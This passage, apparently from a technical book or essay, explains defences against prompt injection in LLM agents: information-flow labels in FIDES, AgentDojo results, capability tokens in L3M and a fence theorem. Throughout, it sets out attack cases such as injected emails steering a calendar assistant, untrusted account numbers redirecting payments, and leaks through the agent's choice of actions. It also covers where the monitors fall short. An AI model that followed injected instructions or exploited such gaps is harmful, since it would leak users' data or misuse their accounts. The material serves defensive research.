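A correct answer can also mislead. If someone posing as a client emails to ask for a meeting on Friday, a model that reads the email correctly will report a meeting request. If a page describes a bug that doesn't exist, "yes" is still the correct answer when L3M's program checks whether the page reports one. A model that reads more accurately doesn't help, because the question is about what the text says, and the text is false.

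The planning model receives the same "yes" in three cases, so it can't tell them apart. The reading model may have found a genuine invoice, it may have found a forged one, or it may have been hijacked and answered "yes" without finding any invoice.

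## Labels that follow untrusted content through the agent

A stranger's email may have determined the quarantined model's "yes", but the word alone doesn't show this. Information-flow control tracks this possible influence by attaching a label to every piece of data. Anything computed from several pieces gets a label at least as restrictive as each of theirs. Before the agent acts, software can use the labels to check what might have influenced the action.

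### How labels combine

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, worked out how such labels should combine. The model sorts data into security classes and specifies which classes information may flow between. In one example, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records. A result computed from a medical record and a financial record belongs to a class that combines both, and may flow only to places cleared for both kinds.

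Write *A* ⊑ *B* if information in class *A* may flow into class *B*, and *A* ⊔ *B* for the class of a result computed from both. Denning requires that:

- *A* ⊑ *A* ⊔ *B* and *B* ⊑ *A* ⊔ *B*
- if *A* ⊑ *C* and *B* ⊑ *C*, then *A* ⊔ *B* ⊑ *C*

The first condition stops a program from using a calculation to copy a value to a place where it may not flow. If a program could store *a* + *b* in a place where *a* may not flow, it could set *b* to zero and store *a* there. The second condition keeps labels from being stricter than necessary. If two numbers may each flow to a place, a program could multiply them there, so their product may flow there too. Together, the conditions make *A* ⊔ *B* the least restrictive class that is at least as restrictive as both *A* and *B*, which mathematicians call their join.

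Denning was mainly concerned with keeping secrets, but the same rule works for integrity. Costa and colleagues use two integrity labels, trusted and untrusted, and treat untrusted as the more restrictive. Anything computed from both kinds of data is therefore untrusted. Their confidentiality label is the set of people who may read a piece of data. When two pieces are combined, only people who could read both may read the result, so the join of their labels is the intersection of the two sets.

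An example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control* shows why this is useful even without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. Once the agent has read both, anything it writes has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't send Marco a reply without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco on the original email, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could reply.

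### The FIDES loop

Costa and colleagues built these labels into a planner called FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System). The loop is easiest to follow in a simpler planner that they also tested, in which the model reads everything. With the meeting assistant, it works like this:

1. A tool returns the last three emails with a label on each. The text is untrusted, and its permitted readers are the sender and the recipients.
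2. The software joins these labels to the label of the context, which is the conversation so far. The context started out trusted and public, because it contained only the developer's instructions and the user's task. It is now untrusted, and its permitted readers are the people who could read all three emails.
3. The software sends the conversation to the model. Whatever the model returns gets the context's label, because the software can't tell which parts of the conversation influenced it.
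4. If the model requests a tool call, a policy engine compares the labels on the call and its arguments with the policy for that tool.
5. If the call satisfies the policy, the software runs it. The result gets the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any data the tool read. If the call violates the policy, the software refuses it. In Costa and colleagues' tests, the model then received a message about the refusal and could try something else.

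Anything the tool writes is labeled the same way. If the assistant creates an event from a stranger's email, the event is still labeled untrusted when the assistant reads the calendar a week later. An attacker therefore can't make an injection look trustworthy by having the agent copy it into the user's files.

An injection that takes over the model can change which calls the model requests, but it can't change the labels or the policy. In this design, the policy engine, which is ordinary software, handles enforcement, although *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) criticises FIDES for leaving it to the model. The paper's fairer criticism is that FIDES targets injections that arrive in tool results, not attackers who type to the agent directly, as anyone can with a public chatbot. FIDES normally treats the user's message as trusted. A developer could label it untrusted, but then the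 context would be untrusted from the first message.

### The two policies

Costa and colleagues' first policy covers consequential actions. It permits a call only if the decision to make it and all of its arguments are trusted. If ℓ₀ is the integrity label of the decision and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are those of the arguments, the condition is

ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = trusted.

The second policy covers confidentiality. It allows a call to send data only if every recipient is already permitted to read it, so the set of recipients *R* must be a subset of the set of permitted readers *S* (*R* ⊆ *S*). This limits what an attacker can learn, but an injection can still determine which call the agent makes.

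A designer can require a call to satisfy both policies or accept either one. Accepting either makes sense when users sometimes want to share private data with someone new. If Alex's agent is about to send Marco the sales figures and has read nothing untrusted, the instruction presumably came from Alex, so the agent can follow it. An injection can't trigger the same disclosure, because reading it would make the context untrusted.

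For the meeting assistant, the first policy blocks all event creation once the model has read the email. The second allows some events. Suppose the assistant has read only one email, which Alice sent to the user and Charlie. Alice and Charlie can already read everything in the context, so the assistant may invite them both. If it has also read emails from two other people that neither Alice nor Charlie received, it may only create an event without guests. The second policy therefore lets anyone get a false appointment into the user's calendar, as long as the event reveals nothing.

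### How one email taints the context

The context's label is the join of the labels of all its messages, so the context is only as trusted as its least trusted message. One untrusted email makes a conversation of a hundred trusted messages untrusted, and adding more trusted messages can't reverse that. Researchers call this tainting. Even if the email was about lunch, the first policy refuses the payment when the user then asks the assistant to pay the rent. Denning describes several earlier systems in which labels could only become more restrictive.

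An agent can taint its context by accident. In one of Costa and colleagues' tests, the user named a Slack channel, but the planner still requested a list of all channels. The channel names were untrusted, so this unnecessary call prevented the planner from finishing the task.

Tainting is so broad because nobody can tell which messages a model's answer depended on. Costa and colleagues mention a less strict method, from Siddiqui and colleagues, which looks for a smaller set of messages that would produce a similar answer. The model then answers again using only those messages, and the new answer gets their label, which may be less restrictive.

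### Hiding values and labelling types

FIDES delays tainting by storing some data in variables, as Willison's design does, but it hides only data that would make the context's label more restrictive. It checks each field of a tool result separately. If an email's timestamp is trusted and its body is not, the planning model receives the timestamp and a variable name in place of the body.

The context then stays trusted, and a single call can mix labels. For example, the planner can make a trusted decision to send a message to a trusted recipient, with an untrusted body that it has never read. A designer can write a policy that permits this combination. The simpler planner can't make such a call after reading the email, because its decision and everything the model writes have the same label.

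If the planner's next action depends on a variable's contents, the planner has to open the variable, and the context then takes on the variable's label. The planner can still make trusted calls before opening the variable, so the order of its actions matters.

Costa and colleagues also add the type of an answer to its label, in order of how much information the type can carry:

true-or-false ⊑ item from a fixed list ⊑ free text.

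A policy can then treat an untrusted true-or-false answer differently from an untrusted paragraph. FIDES could therefore let the meeting assistant act on an answer from its quarantined model. Otherwise, the answer would taint the context like any other untrusted text.

However, the label doesn't record how many answers the planner has opened. Joining a label with itself gives the same label, so the context has the same label after twenty true-or-false answers as after one, even though twenty answers can carry 20 bits. A designer who wants to limit the total number of bits has to count the answers separately.

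*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes the division between a model that reads and a model that acts. A model keeps its tools after reading untrusted content, but labels restrict which calls it can make. In the paper's example, when the agent reads a page from phony.com, the software adds that site to the label and raises an error if the agent then tries to write somewhere reserved for data from the user.

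### What the choice of actions can reveal

These labels don't track every way that information can travel. Denning distinguishes explicit flows, in which a program copies or computes with a value, from implicit ones, in which the value affects which instructions run. For example, if *b* starts at a nonzero number and the program runs "if *a* = 0, set *b* to 0", *b* then reveals whether *a* was zero, although the program never copied *a*. This is true even when *a* wasn't zero and the program didn't change *b*.

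Updating labels as a program runs can miss the instructions that didn't run. Denning illustrates this with a short program by J. S. Fenton, in which *a* is a secret that is either true or false:

```
b = false
c = false
if not a: c = true
if not c: b = true
```

Suppose the system labels a variable secret if the program changes it inside a branch that depends on a secret. If *a* is true, the program skips the third line, so *c* stays false and public. The last line then sets *b* to true, and *b* stays public. If *a* is false, *c* becomes true and secret, and the program skips the last line, so *b* stays false and public. Either way, *b* ends up equal to the secret *a* but is labeled public.

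Denning's solution is to examine the program before it runs, find every variable that a branch might change, and raise those variables' labels whether or not the branch runs. This could work for an agent whose program is written in advance. It is much harder for a planner that chooses each call as it goes, because there is no list of the calls it might have made instead.

FIDES therefore guarantees a weaker property than noninterference, called explicit secrecy. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be two states of the stored data that look the same to someone who can see only public data. Let *g*₁ and *g*₂ be the effects of the action sequences that the agent would choose in each state. Writing ≈ for "looks the same to that person", the two properties are:

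- Explicit secrecy: *g*₁(*d*₁) ≈ *g*₁(*d*₂)
- Noninterference: *g*₁(*d*₁) ≈ *g*₂(*d*₂)

Explicit secrecy applies the same actions to both states, so it ignores anything an observer could learn from the agent's choice of actions.

For example, suppose an agent stores a public web page in a variable and then opens a confidential file about a merger. It emails the page to an outsider if the merger is going ahead, and otherwise does nothing. The confidentiality policy permits the email because anyone may read the page. If the outsider knows this rule, they learn whether the merger is going ahead. If the agent instead always sent one of eight public pages, its choice could reveal three bits. An attacker could try to set up such a rule with an injection in another document that the planner opens. The policy on consequential actions would then block the email, but a tool that needs to satisfy only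 one of the two policies would send it.

Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would make the agent much less useful. They say noninterference would essentially forbid any call that might write public data after any call that might have read a secret. Web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on phones, make the same compromise. The guarantee also does not cover information revealed by the timing of actions or the size of network messages.

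### The AgentDojo experiment

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, pairing each with every attack goal in its setting. They used a single attack template, which assumes the attacker knows the agent's tools, and averaged the results over five runs.

AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers added them. They inferred an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients. For integrity, they marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. This rule is convenient for an experiment, but it assumes the designer knows where attacks will appear.

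In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner looked at the amounts and dates, which counted as trusted, and changed the password because one amount was large. It never opened the untrusted descriptions, so the policy permitted the change. In a real bank account, anyone who sends the user money chooses the amount.

The tested policies were looser than the two described above. For payments, deletions and password changes, the decision to make the call had to be trusted, but the arguments didn't. Emails, Slack messages and new calendar events needed either a trusted decision or recipients who were already allowed to read the data, with an extra rule against untrusted links. Adding people to an existing event had to satisfy both policies.

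With GPT-4o, turning on the policy checks reduced successful injections from 152 to 0 for the ordinary planner and from 21 to 0 for FIDES. With the checks on, FIDES is therefore no safer than the ordinary planner, at least on this benchmark, but it completes more of the user's tasks.

| Tasks completed, no attack | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ordinary planner, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
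| GPT-4o, ordinary planner, checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o, FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4o, FIDES, checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| o1, ordinary planner, no checks | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
| o1, ordinary planner, checks | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% |
| o1, FIDES, no checks | 77.5% | 75.0% | 78.8% | 79.0% |
| o1, FIDES, checks | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

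Averaged across the four settings, full protection cut GPT-4o's completion rate from 84 percent to 50 percent. The rate for OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, fell from 84 percent to 61 percent. The ordinary planner with checks averaged 42 percent with GPT-4o and 44 percent with o1.

Switching from the ordinary planner to FIDES hurt o1 less than GPT-4o, but adding the policy checks hurt it more. Without the checks, FIDES lowered GPT-4o's score by about 24 percentage points, because the model often confused variable names or failed to use the quarantined model properly. o1's score fell by only about 6 points. Adding the checks lowered GPT-4o's score by another 11 points and o1's by another 17. A better model makes fewer mistakes with variables, but it still can't complete a task that the policies forbid.

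In banking and Slack, o1 with checks probably completed nearly as many tasks as these policies allow. It completed 56.2 percent of the banking tasks and 54.3 percent of the Slack tasks, while data-independent tasks make up 56 and 57 percent. These shares aren't strict ceilings, because the policies also permit some data-dependent tasks. Many of the banking failures were deliberate refusals, in which the policy blocked a payment or account change after the planner opened a file of instructions.

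FIDES did not have its usual advantage on the Travel tasks. Many of them use only tools that can run in an untrusted context, so the checks did not lower the ordinary planner's score with GPT-4o and lowered it by only 7 points with o1. FIDES still had the extra work of handling variables.

### What the zero leaves out

Three attacks against FIDES with checks still counted as successful under AgentDojo's own scoring. Some of the successes that Costa and colleagues discounted were only calls that the policy then blocked, but others did what the attacker wanted in ways the policies allow. In one, the agent created a calendar event with no guests. In another, its reply recommended a place the attacker had chosen. The user would presumably have rejected both, so they count as steering even though neither leaks private data.

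The payment policy leaves a more expensive gap. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a named file. Before opening the file, the planner can decide to make a payment, so that decision is trusted. The account number comes from the file and is untrusted, but the tested policy ignores the labels of arguments. An attacker who can put their own account number in the file can therefore receive the money without changing the agent's plan. Requiring a trusted account number would close this gap, but it would also stop the agent from paying an ordinary bill that arrives by email.

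GPT-4o and o1 are also old models. Current models resist injections much better, so an ordinary planner without checks would probably allow fewer than 152 successful attacks today. The tested planner lacked restricted answers, so the results don't show how many more data-dependent tasks FIDES could complete with them.

### Telling the planner about the rules

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that comparisons like the one above overstate the drawbacks of labels. Many real products ask a person to approve every consequential action. An ordinary agent that completes 84 percent of its tasks in a benchmark might need dozens of approvals in practice, whereas an agent with labels needs approval only when a call violates the policy.

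They also built a planner called Prudentia on top of FIDES. In FIDES, the model isn't told the policies the software enforces, so it can trigger them unnecessarily. Prudentia tells the model which policy applies to each tool and what label its context has. Before opening a variable, the model must give its reason and list the calls it will make afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse the variable's contents, which counts as one approval and keeps the context trusted.

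| GPT-5 on AgentDojo | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner, approval for every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary planner with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Upgrading FIDES from GPT-4o to GPT-5 raised the share of tasks it completed without approvals from 50.3 to 57.1 percent. Telling GPT-5 about the policies raised it by another 16 points. The benefit depends on a capable model, since GPT-4o did worse with Prudentia than with FIDES. Kolluri and colleagues also simulated the approvals, counting the calls that would have needed a person's permission and assuming the person would give it.

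The extra planning raises the average cost of a banking task with GPT-4o from about 0.4 cents with the ordinary labelled planner to 1.5 cents with FIDES and 3.9 cents with Prudentia. The researchers hadn't yet tried to reduce these costs, which are already trivial next to a $50,000 payment.

Labels can even help an agent do its job. Kolluri and colleagues tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark of simulated GitLab and Reddit websites. They treated the sites' buttons and text boxes as trusted and hid users' posts from the agent. Depending on the model and site, injections diverted the ordinary agent in 15 to 61 percent of tests but never diverted Prudentia. Prudentia also completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent in every comparison, because the injected text did not distract it. These tasks suited the method unusually well because the agent only had to add a comment or upvote a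 post and never had to read the hidden text.

### Microsoft's release

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature that developers have to turn on. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) illustrates it with an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agent can read reports and files, post comments and edit files. Reports are untrusted, and file contents are private. The comment tool will not run if the context contains anything private, and the editing tool will not run if the context contains anything untrusted.

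If an injection in a report gets the model to read a file of passwords, the software allows the read but blocks the agent from posting the passwords in a comment. If the agent had read nothing private, a limit based only on confidentiality wouldn't stop an injection from making the agent post something false.

By default, the release hides untrusted text from the planning model. When a call violates a policy, developers can have the software either block it or ask a person. They can also turn enforcement off and only track the labels, to test a configuration before it blocks any calls.

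The protection depends on correct labels, which developers mostly have to supply. According to the May announcement, the software treats unlabelled tool output as trusted and public. Microsoft's documentation describes a safer default, which treats it as untrusted. The documentation also says that the feature is available only for Python, with a .NET version "coming soon". Both sources say that a single untrusted item can taint the rest of a run, and that approval requests don't show the user the full details of the labels.

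Microsoft has also worked with GitHub on experimental support in Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. GitHub's server can label what it returns, but separate software has to enforce the labels, according to documentation on pkg.go.dev. The labels mark material from public code repositories as untrusted and material from private ones as trusted. This rule is simple to apply, but if an employee copies a stranger's bug report into a private repository, the copy counts as trusted.

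Microsoft says Copilot CLI supports labels only for selected tools from GitHub's own server. Microsoft has released software that adds labels to other companies' tools, but someone still has to specify how labels pass through each tool and which policy applies to it. Its next steps include restricted answers, finer labels and planners that take the policies into account. Neither of its posts includes figures on how many developers use the feature or how often it has stopped an attack outside a test.

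## Limiting what the agent may do after it has read

Labels, quarantined models and fixed plans restrict how untrusted content can influence an agent. A designer can also assume that some attack will get through and consider what the agent could do then. Engineers were working on this problem decades before language models, because an outsider can also get an ordinary program to misuse its permissions.

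### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare's engineers wanted the compiler to record usage statistics in a file called STAT. They kept STAT in a system directory, so they gave the compiler permission to write any file in that directory.

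The same directory held BILL, the file containing the company's billing records. One customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to BILL, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records with the debugging output.

Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it ran with authority from two sources. It was supposed to use the company's authority to write statistics and the customer's to write debugging output, but the operating system gave it no way to specify which authority to use for each write.

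Checking file names wouldn't have solved this. Customers had good reasons to send output to other directories, so the compiler couldn't forbid that. Refusing only BILL wouldn't have been enough, because the directory held other sensitive files and would later hold more. The engineers added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

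Hardy's solution is a capability, an unforgeable token that names a resource and permits its use. The company gives the compiler a capability for STAT, and the customer gives it one for the debugging file. A customer who has no capability for BILL can't pass one on, and typing the name does nothing because the compiler no longer opens files by name.

### Names and capabilities

Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, illustrates the difference with two Unix commands that copy a file:

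```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

The cp program receives two names and opens the files itself, so it needs permission to open any file the user might name. With cat, the user's shell opens the two files and hands over access to them, and cat needs nothing else. (Unix in fact runs both programs with all of the user's authority, so cat's modest needs go to waste.)

Miller wants every program to have only the authority its job requires, which is known as the principle of least authority. A game of Solitaire has to draw in its window and save a score, but on the common operating systems of 2006 it could also delete the user's files and search their email. With least authority, a corrupted Solitaire could do little worse than report a false score. It's hard to set the right limits when a program starts, because its needs change as it runs. Miller therefore wants each request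 to carry the authority it needs, as when the shell passes two open files to the program cat.

Most agents' tools let the model choose what they act on. An email tool, for example, typically takes an address as text, so a model that can write to one person can write to anyone. If a tool can only reply to a given message, the software fills in the address. An injection in an attachment could still change what the reply says, but not who receives it. If the attacker sent the message, however, the reply goes to them.

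The meeting assistant is harder to fix this way. The email says "Alice and Charlie", and some software has to turn those names into permission to invite them. If it accepts any address in the email, the tool works like cp again. If it accepts only people in the user's address book, the assistant can't invite a new client.

In Miller's model, a program can get a capability in only four ways: it starts with the capability, it creates the resource itself, its creator gives it the capability, or another program that holds the capability passes it on. Reading a text isn't one of these ways, so an email can mention a file but can't give anyone access to it. However, a program that learns data such as a password then has that data, and capabilities can't stop the program from repeating it.

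### Permission and authority

Miller also distinguishes permission from authority. Suppose Alice may write to a system's password file and Bob may not, but Bob may talk to Alice. If Alice writes whatever Bob asks her to, Bob has authority over the file without permission to write to it. Likewise, a stranger who emails an assistant has no permission to use the calendar, and has only as much authority over it as the assistant passes on.

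We can estimate Bob's authority cautiously, by assuming that Alice will do anything she has permission to do, or we can take into account what is known about her behavior, which can give a much smaller estimate. Miller complains that security theorists used only the cautious estimate, and so "proved" that some workable policies were impossible. People who claim that whoever writes the content controls the agent make a similar mistake, because they treat the cautious estimate as a description of what will happen.

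An engineer can often read an ordinary program's code and justify the smaller estimate, but nobody can yet do that for a large language model. That is a good reason to design with the cautious estimate and to reduce it by taking permissions away from the agent.

### A deputy that stays confusable

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave similar advice in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, where David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C doubts that anyone will fully repair a language model, because it has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. David C therefore advises developers to assume that an injection could be as bad as giving the attacker the tools directly, to constrain the agent's actions with ordinary software, and to consider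 not using a language model if they can't accept the remaining risk.

Hardy's repair carries over only partly, because it relied on the compiler's code, which was correct, to use the right capability for each job. If an agent holds one capability to read the user's private notes and another to write to a public web page, a hijacked model can use these two valid capabilities to copy the notes to the page. Capabilities stop an attacker from gaining new powers through the agent, but the attacker can still combine the powers the agent already has.

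David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model is processing information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A stranger can't forward the user's mail, so an assistant can't forward it while reading a stranger's email.

The rule gives a sensible answer for the meeting assistant. Strangers can't normally write in someone's calendar, but they can send an invitation to accept or decline. An assistant that has read a stranger's email could therefore propose an event and leave the user to accept it. The user has to do slightly more work, but a false request can't take up a slot without the user's agreement.

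### How L3M issues tokens

Eisenach and colleagues, whose L3M software includes the three-word reader, built the whole system around the cautious estimate. They assume that an attacker's text has already taken over the model and is choosing its next tool calls. The software then has to hold the model to its grant, a record of the agent's powers that it can't edit. It works roughly as follows:

1. A person writes the first grant, which might cover two project directories and one website.
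2. When the agent starts, the software creates a token for each power in the grant. The file token carries the permitted directories, and the network token carries the permitted hosts.
3. The software offers the model only the tools that those tokens cover. A tool the agent may not use is missing from the list.
4. When the model requests a call, the software passes the matching token to the tool. The basic operations for files, networks and programs all require a token, so a tool's code can't even express an operation without one.
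5. The last piece of code before the operating system checks the call against the token's limits again.

A token is a value inside the running program, and only one module can create each kind. No text that the model reads or writes can create one. Someone could write in a project file that the agent may publish to the main branch, and the model may well try to do so. The attempt fails if the agent's Git token covers only the agent's own branches. An agent can write new tools for itself, but those tools run with the tokens it already has.

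L3M lets a tool run without review if it can undo the tool's effects, as with editing a file, or if a token already limits the tool's reach, as with fetching a page from an approved host. Fetching a page is irreversible, and the request itself can carry data, so a hijacked agent could send private data to an approved host without review. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that approving a destination does not make every disclosure to it acceptable.

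For the remaining tools, a second model reviews each call, and a person decides only if the two models still disagree after a short exchange. In the researchers' tests, 2.4 percent of reviewed calls reached that point.

They also measured how much work an agent can do with only the unreviewed tools. Claude Opus 5 made three attempts at each of 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of jobs done through a computer's command line. In L3M, it scored 27.0 percent with only those tools and 41.7 percent when it could also run arbitrary commands without review. In Claude Code with all permission checks off, it scored 59.5 percent. The gap between 41.7 and 59.5 percent is probably due to L3M not having been tuned yet, rather than to limits on the agent's authority.

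### How authority shrinks with delegation

An L3M agent can start other agents, each with its own grant. The parent requests a grant for the child, and the software refuses any request that goes beyond the parent's own grant. No agent can issue a grant to itself. A parent also lends each child a budget, which the software counts in model calls. A parent with 100 calls left that lends 60 to one child can lend at most 40 to the next.

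This limits the damage from the boundary laundering that Peters-Gill and colleagues found, in which one agent's untrusted data becomes the next agent's trusted instruction. The injection could still travel down the tree, but each new agent would start with no more power than the one that created it. By default, an L3M agent may also write to its parent and grandparent, which usually have larger grants. If a hijacked child reports something false to its parent, the child's small grant doesn't limit what the parent does in response.

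Delegation also lets a designer split up the lethal trifecta. In one of Eisenach and colleagues' examples, a private agent can read a company's source code but has no network access, and a researcher agent can search the web but can't see the code. They communicate only by mail. Let *S* be the source code, *M* the private agent's messages, *E* everything the researcher sends out, and *Z* the public information available. If the private agent's messages are the only route from the code to the researcher, and always total exactly *k* bytes, the data-processing inequality gives

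I(*S*; *E* | *Z*) ≤ I(*S*; *M* | *Z*) ≤ 8*k* bits.

However many pages the researcher visits, it can't reveal more about the code than the messages contained. That can still be enough to leak a password, since a single 200-byte question can hold twelve 128-bit keys. L3M doesn't yet enforce a limit on *k*. The message length must also stay fixed, because a varying length would itself carry information. The timing and number of messages can leak information too.

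### What L3M's proofs cover

L3M is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, so Eisenach and colleagues could prove theorems about the checks that actually run.

| Subject | What they proved | What they assume or leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Files | A path can't climb out of the agent's directories | A separate check at run time has to catch links that lead elsewhere |
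| Tokens | Starting an agent creates tokens only for powers in its grant | The rules for building the software prevent forgery, without a proof |
| Delegation | A new child's grant never exceeds its parent's | A person can later give the child more |
| Budget | One batch of loans can't exceed what the parent had | The proof doesn't extend to later loans and repayments |
| Tools that agents write | A program directly names only approved components | The software that loads the program has to work correctly |

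The theorem for the whole tree of agents limits every descendant to the first agent's recorded grant plus each ancestor's branches and mail. The recorded grant alone fails as a limit after one generation, because a child also receives access to its parent's own branches, which the parent's recorded grant doesn't list. The theorem doesn't keep a descendant within the grant of every agent above it, because a grandparent can later give a grandchild something that the parent lacks.

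No theorem covers a whole session. Eisenach and colleagues prove properties of individual checks and argue informally that together these checks confine the agent. An agent with a special grant to run unrestricted commands is not confined at all. For other agents, the argument relies on trusting the Lean system, the Linux kernel, six small files of C code, several standard programs, the company that runs the model, and the person who writes the first grant. If that person gives one agent access to both private source code and any host, L3M will enforce the grant as written and won't stop the code from leaking.

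### Comparing the agent with one that never obeys

Even with an enforced grant, an injection may still cause the agent to reveal more than the task requires. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (November 2026) gives a way to test for this. The test covers agents that fix their plan before reading untrusted content and that run under a monitor, which is ordinary software that allows or denies each tool call and untrusted read. It compares such an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never obeys anything in the content.

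Let *s* be the user's private data and *m* the attacker's email. Write real(*s*, *m*) for everything the attacker sees the real agent do, and ref(*s*, *m*) for the same thing with the reference agent. The real agent is relatively secure if, for every pair *s*₁ and *s*₂,

- whenever some *m* makes real(*s*₁, *m*) ≠ real(*s*₂, *m*),
- some *m*′ makes ref(*s*₁, *m*′) ≠ ref(*s*₂, *m*′).

If an injection lets the attacker tell two versions of the private data apart, then some email to the reference agent, though not necessarily the same one, must also let the attacker tell them apart.

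In one example, Alice lets her agent send her calendar only to people who ask for a meeting. Suppose she is free on Friday in *s*₁ and busy in *s*₂. An attacker's email doesn't ask for a meeting, but it contains an injection that makes the agent send the calendar anyway, so the attacker can tell *s*₁ from *s*₂. The reference agent, which behaves as Alice wanted, would ignore that email but would send the calendar in response to a genuine request. Noninterference would therefore reject even the reference agent. The real agent disobeyed Alice, but it is relatively secure against this injection because the attacker learned nothing that a genuine request wouldn't have revealed.

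Suppose the agent also has a password reset code in memory from another task, and an injection makes it add the code to its reply. The reference agent would not send the code whatever the email said, because its plan doesn't include sending it. The attacker could therefore tell one code from another from the real agent's reply but not from the reference agent's, so the real agent fails the test.

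Nobody has to write a disclosure policy for each task, because the reference agent's behavior serves as one. The test is therefore only as strict as the plan. A plan to send a whole calendar to anyone who asks is too permissive, but an agent that follows it still satisfies relative security.

The test also compares secrets two at a time, which can hide a large leak. Suppose the honest task lets a sender guess a four-digit code and learn whether the guess is right. A sender can tell any two codes apart by guessing one of them, so the definition above accepts an injection that reveals the entire code. That injection gives the attacker about 13.3 bits at once, while an honest guess nearly always gets a "no". A stricter version in the paper rules this out by requiring the reference agent's email to depend only on what the attacker actually sent and not on the secret. The calendar example passes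 that version too.

### The fence theorem

A fence is a monitor that takes tools away from the agent when the agent first reads untrusted content. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proves that a fence is enough for relative security, whatever the plan and whatever text the model mistakes for instructions. The result requires the fence to revoke every tool that an injection could call, no later than the first untrusted read, and never restore any of them.

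In the proof, the real agent differs from the reference agent only when it makes an injected call. By then the monitor has revoked the tool, so the monitor silently denies the call and the agent carries on with its plan. Nothing else changes, so every run of the real agent looks to the attacker just like a run of the reference agent.

Each step of that argument needs a condition:

- Each injection produces a single tool call. An injection that can also change the plan's stored values may not need a call of its own. If the plan is to send an email back to its author, the injection could replace the stored email with a secret, and the plan's own call would then send it. Running the injected steps on a throwaway copy of the data solves this, provided the fence also covers reads.
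- The model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance. It can't decide when to obey by looking at a secret or at the monitor's earlier answers. A real model may well do both, since it reads all of these in one context, and the paper leaves such models to future work.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing, and never learns about denied calls. An error message or a public log could break this condition.
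- Trusted software runs the plan exactly as written, and the model can't reach any tool or untrusted source except through the monitor.

For agents that run indefinitely, the model also can't go on obeying injections forever, or the plan would never advance.

The theorem assumes that the attacker chooses which content the model treats as instructions. These conditions therefore don't depend on how persuasive the injection is or how well the model resists it, and a cleverer attack of the same kind can't defeat the theorem.

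A fence, like FIDES's policy on consequential actions, stops the meeting assistant from creating the event once it has opened the email. A fence suits an assistant that only summarizes the email for its user, because that task needs no outgoing call afterward.

### Why a late fence fails

Revoking the sending tool just before the agent reads something secret may not be enough. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* compares three points at which to impose the restriction.

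| Order of steps | What an injected message could reveal |
|---|---|
| Read the email, read the secret, revoke sending | The secret, and anything already in memory |
| Read the email, revoke sending, read the secret | Anything already in memory |
| Revoke sending, read the email, read the secret | Nothing |

The model may obey an injection at any moment after reading it, so an agent that reads an email before its actions are restricted has a chance to send something out. The risk remains even if the restrictions take effect before the agent opens the secret, because many agents start work with data from earlier sessions, such as a reset code.

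Giving a tool back is equally risky. Suppose an agent handles one email a day and gets its sending tool back each morning when it reads a trusted report. Yesterday's email is still in the conversation, so the model can follow instructions in it today and send out the new report. Starting each day with an empty conversation prevents this, unless the agent has a long-term memory that loads old text into each new conversation. In that case, the monitor must treat the memory as untrusted content too.

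### Approving a tool and approving a call

If a task requires the agent to send something after reading, the user can approve it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that the scope of the approval matters a lot.

Suppose an agent reads an email and Alice approves a reply for it to send. In one design, a monitor lets the agent send one message after she approves, whatever that message says. An injection can act just after her approval and use it to send her private data to an attacker. The monitor then blocks the reply she approved because the approval has already been used.

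In the other design, Alice approves the exact message. An injected call succeeds only if it would send that same message, which then goes out slightly early. As long as the model eventually stops obeying injections, the agent sends every reply she approves and nothing else.

There is still a small leak through timing. Suppose the injection tries to send the private data *s*. If *s* is identical to the approved reply, the message goes out one step sooner, so an attacker who can measure the timing learns whether the two are equal. This hardly matters when *s* is a long document, but it could matter if both are short, such as "yes" and "no".

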